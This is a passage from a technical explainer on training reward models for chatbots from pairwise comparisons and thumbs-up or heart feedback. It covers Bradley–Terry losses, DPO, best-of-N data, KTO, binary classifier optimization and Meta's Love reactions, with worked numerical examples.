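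Disagreement between raters still produced ties. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result, which came to zero for 22% of pairs. They excluded these pairs, along with those on which the raters disagreed widely. Removing the disagreements was bound to raise agreement, which went from 0.49 in the raw data to 0.88 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

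The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the preference (r = 0.90). Raters gave the ratings first, so some of this correlation may come from raters wanting their preferences to match their ratings. But when the helpfulness ratings were equal, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, and subtracting the ratings would have lost those preferences.

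Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same language model with 70 billion parameters:

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Predicting helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margins | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

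Multiplying the loss by strength is equivalent to counting a "much better" judgment three times. This weighting helped here, while margins did not. Ratings scored 93.0 and the best preference-only method scored 92.7, a difference too small to separate them on a test of 2,985 items. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. Combining the two formats gave a slightly higher score than either alone.

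The formats differed more in what the scores meant. The model trained on ratings usually gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, so a developer could discard every answer below a chosen level. The best model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark, and these were meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

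## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

A pairwise reward model is a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network computes the utilities. For a prompt x, the network gives one score to the answer the rater chose and another to the answer she rejected. Training minimizes

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

averaged over all the recorded comparisons. Each term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, so this is maximum likelihood under another name.

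Developers usually build the network from a language model. As Lambert describes, they add a small final layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number. That state is a list of features, and Liu, Shi and Sun give its length as 4,096 for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. In practice, training adjusts these features as well as the final layer. If the features stayed fixed, fitting the final layer would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

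### One training step by hand

Suppose a reward model has only two features, directness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words, with current weights of 0.2 and 0.4. A rater reads two answers to a question about boiling eggs and picks a direct one of 50 words over a rambling one of 150 words.

The model scores the chosen answer 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the rejected one 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. It therefore assigns the rater's choice a probability of σ(−0.2), or 45.0%, and the loss is 0.80.

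Training reduces the loss by changing each weight in proportion to the probability of the opposite choice, 1 − 0.450 = 0.550, times the difference between the two answers on that feature. The difference is +1 for directness and −1 for length, so with a step size of 0.5, the weight on directness rises by 0.5 × 0.550 = 0.275, to 0.475, and the weight on length falls by the same amount, to 0.125. The scores become 0.54 and 0.19, the probability of the rater's choice rises to 58.7%, and the loss falls to 0.53.

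This comparison changes the score of nearly every answer to every prompt, whereas in a table of separate utilities it would have changed only two entries. For example, a direct 100-word answer about inheritance tax still scores 0.6, but a rambling 200-word answer has dropped from 0.8 to 0.25. One judgment about eggs has reversed the order of two answers about tax that nobody compared. Developers use a network because it generalizes in this way, but the generalization may be wrong, since the rater may want brevity about eggs and detail about tax.

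### From simulated robots to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss in training agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which showed better behaviour. The network predicted a reward for each moment, and a clip's utility was the sum of these rewards. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to increase the predicted reward.

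Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability of a choice to

0.9 σ(gap) + 0.05.

Their reason was that people sometimes make mistakes, however large the difference between two clips. Suppose a rater picks a clip that the model scores 6 units below the other. Plain Bradley–Terry gives this choice a probability of 0.25%, and the gradient pushes the score gap towards the rater's choice with a strength of 0.998, out of a maximum of 1. With the allowance, the probability is 5.2% and the strength is only 0.04, so one mistake on an easy pair does little harm. The usual loss for chatbots has no such allowance.

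On eight robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. The Atari results were mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system did better at a driving game than one trained on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. But it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing.

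Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons are worse than numerical rewards by training the network to predict each clip's true total reward by least squares. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, even though each comparison contains less information. They attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes regression difficult. On Atari, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, the two methods often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better.

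The method reached chatbots through InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. When the developers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in up to eight of them. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into one training step solved the problem. (The comparisons within a ranking still aren't independent, as the likelihood assumes. For example, they can never form a cycle.)

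Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data it had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters.

The raters' own disagreement limits how high these figures can go. Two raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair of answers were equally hard to judge, 83.6% of raters would side with the majority on each pair, and a perfect model would be right 83.6% of the time. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest split raters evenly, a perfect model would be right only 72.6% of the time. The limit lies between these figures, so the reward model may have been close to it or more than ten points below it.

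### Answers that appear in only one comparison

Bradley and Terry had a few options and many comparisons of each. Chatbot leaderboards still have this kind of data. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites one with 130 chatbots and 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot. Data for a reward model often contain N answers but only N/2 comparisons, because each answer is compared only once. That is too few to estimate a separate utility for each answer, which takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

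A network avoids this limit by estimating one function of the features instead of N utilities. Statisticians have done the same for sports teams since the 1970s, using facts such as funding to predict the strength of a team that has not played yet.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a neural network's predicted choice probabilities and reward differences approach the true values as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of known features, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that very one-sided pairs are rare. They also assume that the network has a suitable size and that training comes close to the best possible fit. The error bound for reward differences contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is close to the pair's win rate, so the bound is loosest for one-sided pairs.

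The theorem guarantees very little at realistic sample sizes. With n comparisons and d features, the bound on the error in the probabilities shrinks roughly as n^(−a/(a + d)), where a depends on how smooth the reward is and how rare one-sided pairs are. If a is 4 and d is 4,096, halving the bound takes about 2¹⁰²⁵ times as many comparisons, far more than any real dataset contains. The InstructGPT raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, which gives roughly 200,000 comparisons or more. If reward models work well with so few, the rewards people care about must be much simpler functions of the features than the theorem allows.

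### A classifier in place of Bradley–Terry

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model used to find good answers doesn't need accurate choice probabilities. It only has to put the answers in the right order, a property they call *order consistency*, so any increasing function of the true reward is sufficient.

They prove that a model that agrees with more than 85% of fresh noisy labels will also mostly agree with the true order. The InstructGPT raters disagreed so often that even a perfect model could not have agreed with more than 83.6% of their labels, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to data like that.

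Many methods besides Bradley–Terry aim to rank answers correctly. Sun and colleagues propose one that drops the pairs, labels every winner 1 and every loser 0, and trains a classifier to predict the label of a single answer. The classifier's log odds serve as the reward. This is the conversion from comparisons to accept labels discussed earlier, in which a random opponent sets the threshold. It preserves order as long as answers face similar opponents, and it works with any standard classifier.

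*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a longer version of the same work, compares the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. Six language models wrote answers to prompts from two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model replaced the human rater. The experimenters treated its scores as the true utilities and drew each label from a logistic curve, varying the curve's steepness so that the share of wrong labels ranged from 5% to 38%. They trained a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier network and a classifier made of decision trees on 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. They tested each one by having it pick the best of 500 new answers to a prompt and looking up the true utility of its pick.

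The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, and their advantage grew as the labels got noisier. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Human data are probably noisier than that, since the agreement figures for InstructGPT imply that between 16% and 27% of labels differ from the majority label.

The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the classifiers' advantage must come from how well each method estimates scores from limited, noisy data, not from a flaw in how that model describes choice. Real raters may depart from the model in ways that favour either method.

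Sun and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts. Two answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality, which makes the labels unreliable. In one example, the utilities of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and raters get 67.5% of comparisons right. If the average utility also varied between prompts with the same standard deviation, raters would get 72.5% right when comparing answers across prompts. In the experiments, comparisons across prompts gave better reward models. The gain was largest when the two answers to each prompt were of middling quality, and small when they were the best and the worst of ten.

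This result depends more on the simulation, because the artificial rater uses the same scale for every prompt. A person may have no clear idea whether an answer about eggs is better than an answer about inheritance tax.

### When the right order is enough

Order consistency is enough if the developer uses the scores only to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, because the pick depends only on the order of the scores. They could be stretched differently for each prompt without changing any pick.

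Reinforcement learning needs more. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x, and p_ref(y|x) for the same probability before training. Training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log(p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x))

over the answers the model writes. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution,

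p\*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To check it, take logarithms, which gives r(x, y) = β log(p\*(y|x)/p_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and substitute this for r in the quantity above. The average becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log(p(y|x)/p\*(y|x)). That last average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best the model can do.

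The sizes of the rewards therefore determine how often the trained model gives each answer. Suppose the original model gives A, B and C equally often and β is 1. These three sets of rewards all have the same order:

| Rewards of A, B, C | How often the trained model gives A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.4, −0.8 | 63.1%, 28.4%, 8.5% |
| 2.4, 0.8, −1.6 | 82.0%, 16.5%, 1.5% |
| 1.2, 1.1, −0.8 | 49.0%, 44.4%, 6.6% |

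Doubling β would undo the doubling in the second row, but no value of β turns the third row into the first. Sun and colleagues claim that order is enough for contextual bandits, where a system picks one action in each situation. That is true if the system can always take the best action and is not penalized for drift. Chatbot training penalizes drift, and a change to the network that improves some answers may worsen others, so the sizes of the gains and losses matter. The experiments with 12,000 runs tested only picking answers, not reinforcement learning. In the robotics work, Christiano and colleagues noted that the relative sizes of rewards matter for learning.

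Averages over prompts also depend on the size of the rewards, not just their order. Suppose one chatbot gets true rewards of 2 on a question about eggs and 0 on one about tax, while another gets 0.8 on both. The first has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.8. A reward model that output the square root of the true reward would preserve every ordering, but it would give the first chatbot an average of 0.71 and the second 0.89. The free constant for each prompt doesn't affect which chatbot has the higher average, because it shifts both averages equally.

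### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for p\* in reverse. If a reward determines the best language model, then a language model also determines a reward, namely the one it would be best for:

r(x, y) = β log(p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is a problem, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels β log Z(x), and the pairwise loss becomes

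−log σ(β log(p(chosen|x)/p_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(p(rejected|x)/p_ref(rejected|x))).

Every quantity in the formula is a probability that a language model can compute. A developer can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The first row of the table above can be used to check this. Training raised A's probability from 33.3% to 63.1% and lowered B's from 33.3% to 28.4%. With β = 1, the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is 0.64 for A and −0.16 for B. The difference, 0.8, is the utility gap between A and B. Adding the missing constant, log Z = 0.56, to each logarithm recovers the utilities 1.2 and 0.4.

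Rafailov and colleagues prove that leaving out the constant loses no generality, because it affects neither the choice probabilities nor which language model is best. DPO in effect picks the one version of the reward for which Z(x) is 1.

The gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, each update is weighted by the probability that the current model gives to the opposite choice. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. However, the loss can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less likely. If its probability halves while the rejected answer's falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the difference between their logarithms rises by 1.6, which lowers the loss. The lost probability goes to other answers, which the rater may never have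 seen.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as reinforcement learning or better. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to those from reinforcement learning in 58% of comparisons. However, Sun and colleagues cite a later study, by Ivison and others in 2024, in which training a separate reward model gave better results. They add that a separate reward model can pick the best of several answers after training, which is harder with methods that don't train one.

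### When the chosen answer is the best of N

Developers often have a language model write N answers to a prompt and record the one a judge rates best as the chosen answer. The rejected answer is either the worst of the N or one picked at random from the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such data if the judge never makes a mistake.

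The mathematics is simplest when the rejected answer is a fresh draw from the language model. Let F be an answer's percentile, the share of the model's answers to that prompt that are no better. An answer is the best of N only if the other N − 1 answers are all worse, so its chance of being chosen is proportional to how often the model writes it, times F^(N−1). Now take two answers with percentiles F and F′, and compare how often the first is chosen and the second rejected with how often the reverse happens. The rates at which the model writes the two answers cancel, which leaves odds of

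(F / F′)^(N−1).

These are Bradley–Terry odds in which an answer's strength is its percentile F raised to the power N − 1. (This assumes that any particular answer is rare, which is true of long texts.) An answer at the 90th percentile has a 64% chance of beating one at the 50th when N = 2, and an 85% chance when N = 4. The learned reward is (N − 1) log F, plus a constant for each prompt.

If the judge never makes mistakes, the learned reward ranks answers correctly but contains no information about how much they differ in quality. Suppose a chatbot's answers about eggs are all nearly equally good, while its answers about tax range from excellent to ruinous. On both prompts, the reward model will score an answer at the 90th percentile the same distance above one at the 50th. This does no harm when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several answers, but in reinforcement learning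 it gives a trivial improvement about eggs the same weight as an important one about tax. A fallible judge would preserve some of the difference, because she would make more mistakes when comparing the answers about eggs.

In practice, the rejected answer comes from the same batch as the chosen one, so the chosen answer is always the better of the two. No finite gap between their scores then fits best, just as no finite score fits best for an option that has never lost. If the size of the scores is limited, the fitted gaps approach those of the simpler version as N grows. The difference between the two sets of gaps shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) when the rejected answer is random, and exponentially when it is the worst of the batch.

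#### How large N should be

Increasing N widens the gaps between rewards, which makes the order of two answers easier to learn. It also concentrates the data on the best answers, leaving few comparisons between middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when comparisons are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful.

Their simulations support this. With few comparisons, large values of N gave the most accurate reward models. From about 8,000 comparisons on, N = 2 did at least as well as any other value, and with 131,072 comparisons it was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8. When a Llama model wrote the answers and an existing reward model judged them, a large N again helped with few comparisons, but a small N only matched it once there were more. For example, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, which needed half as many answers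 (16,384 instead of 32,768).

When human labels are scarce, a large N saves effort only if a rater can see at a glance which of many options is best, as may be possible with pictures. If raters judge two answers at a time, a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N answers, or 15 for N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues state that it takes at most log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, 2,048 examples with N = 16 require 30,720 judgments, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 examples with N = 2.

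The choice of candidate answers also affects what the reward model learns, because the learned gap between two answers grows with the share of candidates whose quality lies between them. In a test of whether answers are harmful, adding more low-scoring candidates improved accuracy, since these tend to lie between harmful and acceptable answers, while adding more high-scoring candidates reduced it. Adding more of the highest-scoring candidates also reduced accuracy in a test of telling correct solutions to school mathematics problems from plausible wrong ones.

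### Current practice

The pairwise loss is still the standard way to train a reward model on preferences. In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry reward model the most common kind and says most preference tuning uses it. Developers usually train these models for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Liu, Shi and Sun likewise describe a reward model followed by reinforcement learning as the standard procedure, with DPO as the main one-stage alternative. The comparisons increasingly come from other AI models instead of people, but the loss is the same.

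Preferences now play a smaller part in training as a whole. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which requires no model of anyone's preferences.

Two other methods replace the single score from a network. A *generative reward model* is a language model that judges an answer by writing text, such as a critique followed by a verdict. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and a language model checks the answer against each one. Lambert covers both methods alongside the pairwise loss. It is hard to tell how far these methods have replaced the pairwise loss in leading chatbots because, as he notes, much of the research stays inside large companies.

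For reasoning problems, developers can also train an *outcome reward model*, which predicts whether an answer is correct. It is trained on answers labeled right or wrong, with a loss of −log σ(r) for a correct answer and −log(1 − σ(r)) for an incorrect one. This loss is the negative log-likelihood of an accept model with its threshold at zero. Lambert describes outcome reward models as a fairly small niche. They usually make a prediction at every token of the answer. A related kind, the *process reward model*, scores each reasoning step.

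## Reward models trained on approvals and rejections

A person using a chatbot normally sees one answer at a time, so a thumbs-up or a heart is an accept judgment. To get a comparison, a developer has to generate a second answer and find someone to read both. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of 5 to 10 minutes and $10 to $30 for each expert comparison. Yes–no feedback is cheaper and far more plentiful, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, expected its volume to make up for its weaker signal. It also comes from the people who use the chatbot rather than from annotators following a developer's guidelines. Mainly for that reason, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on reactions from users of Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

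### A classifier with a threshold

The simplest method is to train a network to predict whether a person will accept a response. The loss is

−log σ(r(x, y) − τ) for an accepted response, and −log σ(τ − r(x, y)) for a rejected one.

This *cross-entropy* loss is the one described earlier for outcome reward models, with the threshold τ made explicit. Developers usually omit τ, which sets the threshold to zero, so the network learns how far each response lies above or below the rater's threshold.

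If p is the predicted probability of acceptance, each approval pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p, and each rejection pushes it down in proportion to p. For the reader whose threshold is 0.5, A's correct score is 0.7, which gives p = 0.668. At that score, an approval has a strength of 0.332 and a rejection 0.668. The reader accepts A 66.8% of the time, so the upward and downward pushes balance.

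Scores learned from approvals and rejections have a meaningful zero, unlike pairwise scores, but they also depend on how strict the users are and how easy the prompt is. A network can therefore lower its loss by learning which conversations tend to get approved, without learning which answers are better.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when its training data contain no pairs. They took a public dataset of helpfulness comparisons, kept one response at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A classifier trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at predicting new comparisons than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the intact pairs. The gap shrank as the data grew and became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

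However, these labels came from splitting comparisons rather than from accept judgments, so a 0 didn't mean anyone had found the response unacceptable. About half the labels were positive, and every response in the training set had a label. The experiment therefore measures the harm from losing the pairing, but not from relying on users who differ in strictness and mostly give no feedback.

Leaving out unrated responses can distort the estimated utilities. Suppose a user clicks thumbs-up when her noisy reaction to a response is above 4, thumbs-down when it is below −4, and nothing otherwise. A response with utility 0.8 gets a thumbs-up 3.9% of the time and a thumbs-down 0.8% of the time, while a response with utility 0 gets each 1.8% of the time. A developer who trains only on the clicks will estimate a gap of 1.57 between the two responses, nearly twice the true gap, because a higher utility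 makes a thumbs-up more likely and a thumbs-down less likely. Counting silence as rejection recovers the gap of 0.8 but treats a thumbs-down the same as silence.

### Where the reference point belongs

Developers can also train the language model on accept judgments directly, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does with comparisons. The *implied reward* of a response is

r(x, y) = β log(p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)),

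which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. This leaves out the constant β log Z(x), which cancels when DPO compares two responses. It doesn't cancel in an accept judgment, so for a fully trained model the probability of acceptance is

σ(r(x, y) − [τ − β log Z(x)]).

The quantity in square brackets is the *reference point*, the reward level that the training method treats as the border between good and bad responses. In the earlier example, where the original model gives A, B and C equally often and β is 1, log Z is 0.56, so a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a reference point of −0.06.

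Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real chatbot, so KTO and binary classifier optimization use substitutes estimated from each batch of training data.

#### KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues named KTO after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They assume that a person judges a response against everything the chatbot might have written. Their reference point, z, is accordingly the average implied reward of the current model's own responses, which is β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. With equal weights on both labels, the loss is

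1 − σ(r − z) for an accepted response, and 1 − σ(z − r) for a rejected one.

Sampling new responses at every step would be slow, so KTO estimates z by pairing each prompt in the batch with the response to a different prompt and averaging the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs. It avoids the correct pairs because people often picked those responses for being very good or very bad, so their rewards are unusually large in magnitude. If the average is negative, KTO replaces it with zero, since a divergence can't be negative. For example, mismatched rewards of −0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1 average −0.15, so z becomes 0. Training then treats z as a fixed number.

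KTO's loss looks like cross-entropy without the logarithm, but it has a different minimum. If people accept a response with probability a, and q = σ(r − z), the average loss is a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q. This is linear in q, so it is lowest at q = 1 if a is above one half and at q = 0 if a is below. With z fixed and nothing else to limit the rewards, training would push A's reward up and the rewards of B and C down forever, although the reader accepts B 47.5% of the time and C only 21.4%. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = a, which preserves the distances between the responses' rewards. KTO therefore doesn't estimate utilities, even in principle. It learns which responses a majority accepts, and the size of the rewards depends on how long training runs and on what limits the network.

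Unequal weights move this dividing line. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the labels so that approvals count in total for 1 to 1.5 times as much as rejections. If there is one approval for every ten rejections and each approval counts ten times as much as a rejection, the line falls from 50% to 1/11, or 9.1%, which is the average acceptance rate. KTO then favours responses that are accepted more often than average, whether or not most people accept them.

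KTO nevertheless matched or beat DPO at every size when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% on a set of school mathematics problems when trained with KTO, compared with 40.0% when trained with DPO. In another test, human judges preferred KTO's responses over reference answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, on 214 prompts each.

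Nearly all the data in these experiments came from comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues relabelled winners as desirable and losers as undesirable, an assumption they call naive. They also trained a model on only one response per prompt, which reduced the data by 72%. GPT-4 chose this model's responses over the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs. That difference is within the margin of error, and the labels still came from rankings rather than users' approvals.

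#### Binary classifier optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, keep the cross-entropy loss and derive a reference point from DPO. Let r_c and r_r be the implied rewards of a chosen and a rejected response. For any reference point δ,

−log σ(r_c − r_r) < −log σ(r_c − δ) − log σ(δ − r_r).

The left side is the DPO loss for the pair, and the right side is the cross-entropy loss for labelling the chosen response "accepted" and the other "rejected". The inequality can be checked by setting a = r_c − δ and b = δ − r_r. The left side is then the logarithm of 1 + e^(−(a + b)), and the right side is the logarithm of (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)), which multiplies out to the same expression plus e^(−a) + e^(−b).

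Those two extra terms are smallest when δ lies midway between r_c and r_r. If r_c is −1 and r_r is −3, the DPO loss is 0.13, while the cross-entropy loss is 1.36 with δ at 0 and 0.63 with δ at −2. Jung and colleagues therefore set δ halfway between the average reward of the accepted responses and that of the rejected ones. They use a running average to keep δ steady from batch to batch.

As they acknowledge, lowering an upper bound doesn't always lower the quantity it bounds. The argument also depends on having a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contain few such pairs, so the argument offers little support for using a single δ across prompts.

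Neither method's reference point is an estimate of the rater's threshold. If the reader judges A, B and C equally often, the accept model requires a reference point of −0.06. For the fully trained model, KTO's formula gives 0.24 and the formula of Jung and colleagues gives −0.27. Changing the reader's threshold would not affect KTO's value.

#### What a misplaced reference point does

The reference point determines how strongly each label affects training. For a response that lies exactly on the true border, the gradient with respect to its reward has these strengths:

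| Reference point | Approval, cross-entropy | Rejection, cross-entropy | Either label, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right place | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 units too high | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 3 units too low | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |

When the reference point is too high, cross-entropy produces a large gradient for approvals and almost none for rejections. KTO produces a small gradient for both, because its gradient is proportional to q(1 − q), which shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. This helps when labels are wrong. If someone clicks thumbs-up by mistake on a terrible response, the click has almost no effect under KTO but nearly its full effect under cross-entropy. However, KTO also gives little weight to correct labels that contradict what the model has learned so far, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that it may underfit for this reason.

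Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's reference point is too high in practice. As a language model moves away from the original, the average implied reward of the original model's responses must fall below zero, but KTO's reference point cannot. In the example with A, B and C, the average falls to −0.30. When they trained a Llama model with KTO, the reference point dropped to zero early in training, and the model stayed much closer to the original than one trained with DPO.

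Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected such a collapse when developers first fine-tune the model on the same approved responses, and suggested setting z to zero in that case. They found that removing the reference point from a model fine-tuned on other data lowered its score by 4.0 points on the mathematics problems and 3.6 on a test of general reasoning.

The two groups' results seem to conflict over the shape of the loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues put the logarithm back into KTO, scores on the same two tests fell by 11.0 and 9.4 points. Jung and colleagues use the logarithm and report better results than KTO. The reference point seems to explain their advantage, because in their experiments cross-entropy with δ at zero performed about as well as KTO, and moving δ to the midpoint brought it roughly level with DPO. The groups also used different tests. Jung and colleagues mainly used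 GPT-4o to judge chat responses, rather than problems with checkable answers.

In their experiment closest to accept data, Jung and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters scored each response for helpfulness. They counted the top score as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, which made 39% of the labels positive. Their method beat DPO with all four language models they tried, while KTO beat DPO only with the smaller ones. On other chat benchmarks the advantage was smaller and less consistent. They say their main limitation is the lack of any benchmark with real yes–no feedback.

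### Labels without approvals

Some recent methods apply the accept model to responses that nobody has accepted or rejected. Lee, Lim and colleagues start with a small set of comparisons and a large set of unlabelled responses, taken from texts that developers use for fine-tuning. As training proceeds, their method

1. estimates how the rewards of winning responses and of losing responses are distributed;
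2. sets a threshold where the fewest winners would fall below it and the fewest losers above it;
3. labels each unlabelled response a winner or a loser according to its side of the threshold;
4. gradually gives these invented labels more weight and the real comparisons less.

With 611 comparisons and about 20,800 unlabelled responses, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model achieved a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on a standard chat benchmark. The best competing method reached 19.1% with ten times as many comparisons. But a competing method did equally well with a Llama model and the smaller set of comparisons.

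Lee, Lim and colleagues prove that some threshold separates every winner from every loser, but only if the two groups' rewards are far enough apart. For 611 pairs and 95% confidence, their condition requires the averages to be about nine standard deviations apart. Noisy preferences would normally produce a much smaller gap, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

The method also derives its threshold from comparisons, so the threshold isn't anyone's standard of acceptability. Some of the benefit may come from imitating good writing. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model explains how to sew on a button in numbered steps, much like an unlabelled text that the method had marked as a winner.

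Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, adapt a chatbot to one user by treating the texts she wrote as accepted and other people's texts as rejected. But other people also write clear sentences and sensible headlines, and training would penalize these too. To correct for this, they assume that a share α of the other texts would suit the user equally well. They calculate the loss from labelling her own texts "rejected", multiply it by α, and subtract the result from the loss on other people's texts. After rescaling, the difference estimates the loss on the texts that really differ from hers.

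The evaluation used five writing tasks and scored each output by how many words it shared with what the user had written. For reviews, KTO scored 0.298 and binary classifier optimization 0.315, slightly below the 0.319 for ordinary fine-tuning on the user's own texts. The corrected method scored 0.353. The uncorrected methods did poorly at least partly because many of their "rejected" labels were wrong, and changing the threshold would not fix those labels.

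The reference point was also skewed when one label was much more common than the other. Suppose accepted texts have an average reward of 2 and rejected ones −2. If there are nine rejected texts for each accepted one, the average over the whole batch is −1.6 instead of the midpoint, 0. Ma and colleagues prevent this by keeping a separate running average for each label. They attribute the fault to binary classifier optimization, although the formula Jung and colleagues give already averages the two groups separately.

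### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues worked with Love reactions, the hearts that Meta AI users can attach to a response by pressing and holding it. Users whose share of hearted responses on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in their second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These are correlations, but they were one reason Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs.

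Only about 0.1% of responses receive a heart, so Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had a heart. They labeled responses without a heart as 0 and trained a classifier with the cross-entropy loss.

#### Changing the share of approvals

Oversampling hearts changes the predicted probabilities but, with logistic noise, not the utility differences. The original odds of a heart are 1 to 999, and in the training set they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. If the sampling depends only on whether a response got a heart, it multiplies every response's odds by the same factor:

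111 × e^(u − τ) = e^(u − (τ − log 111)).

Since log 111 is 4.71, the resampling lowers the threshold by 4.71 and doesn't change any u. A developer can recover the true probability of a heart by subtracting 4.71 from the classifier's log odds.

For instance, suppose one response would get a heart 0.1% of the time and another 0.2%. In the resampled data, these rates become 10.0% and 18.2%. The gap in log odds remains 0.69, but the gap on the z scale grows from 0.21 to 0.37. An analyst who assumed normal noise and used the cumulative normal curve would therefore overestimate the difference between the responses by 76%.

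#### Predicting reactions

The classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations, and resampling doesn't affect this figure. But hearts are more common in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing, so a classifier could score well just by recognizing those kinds.

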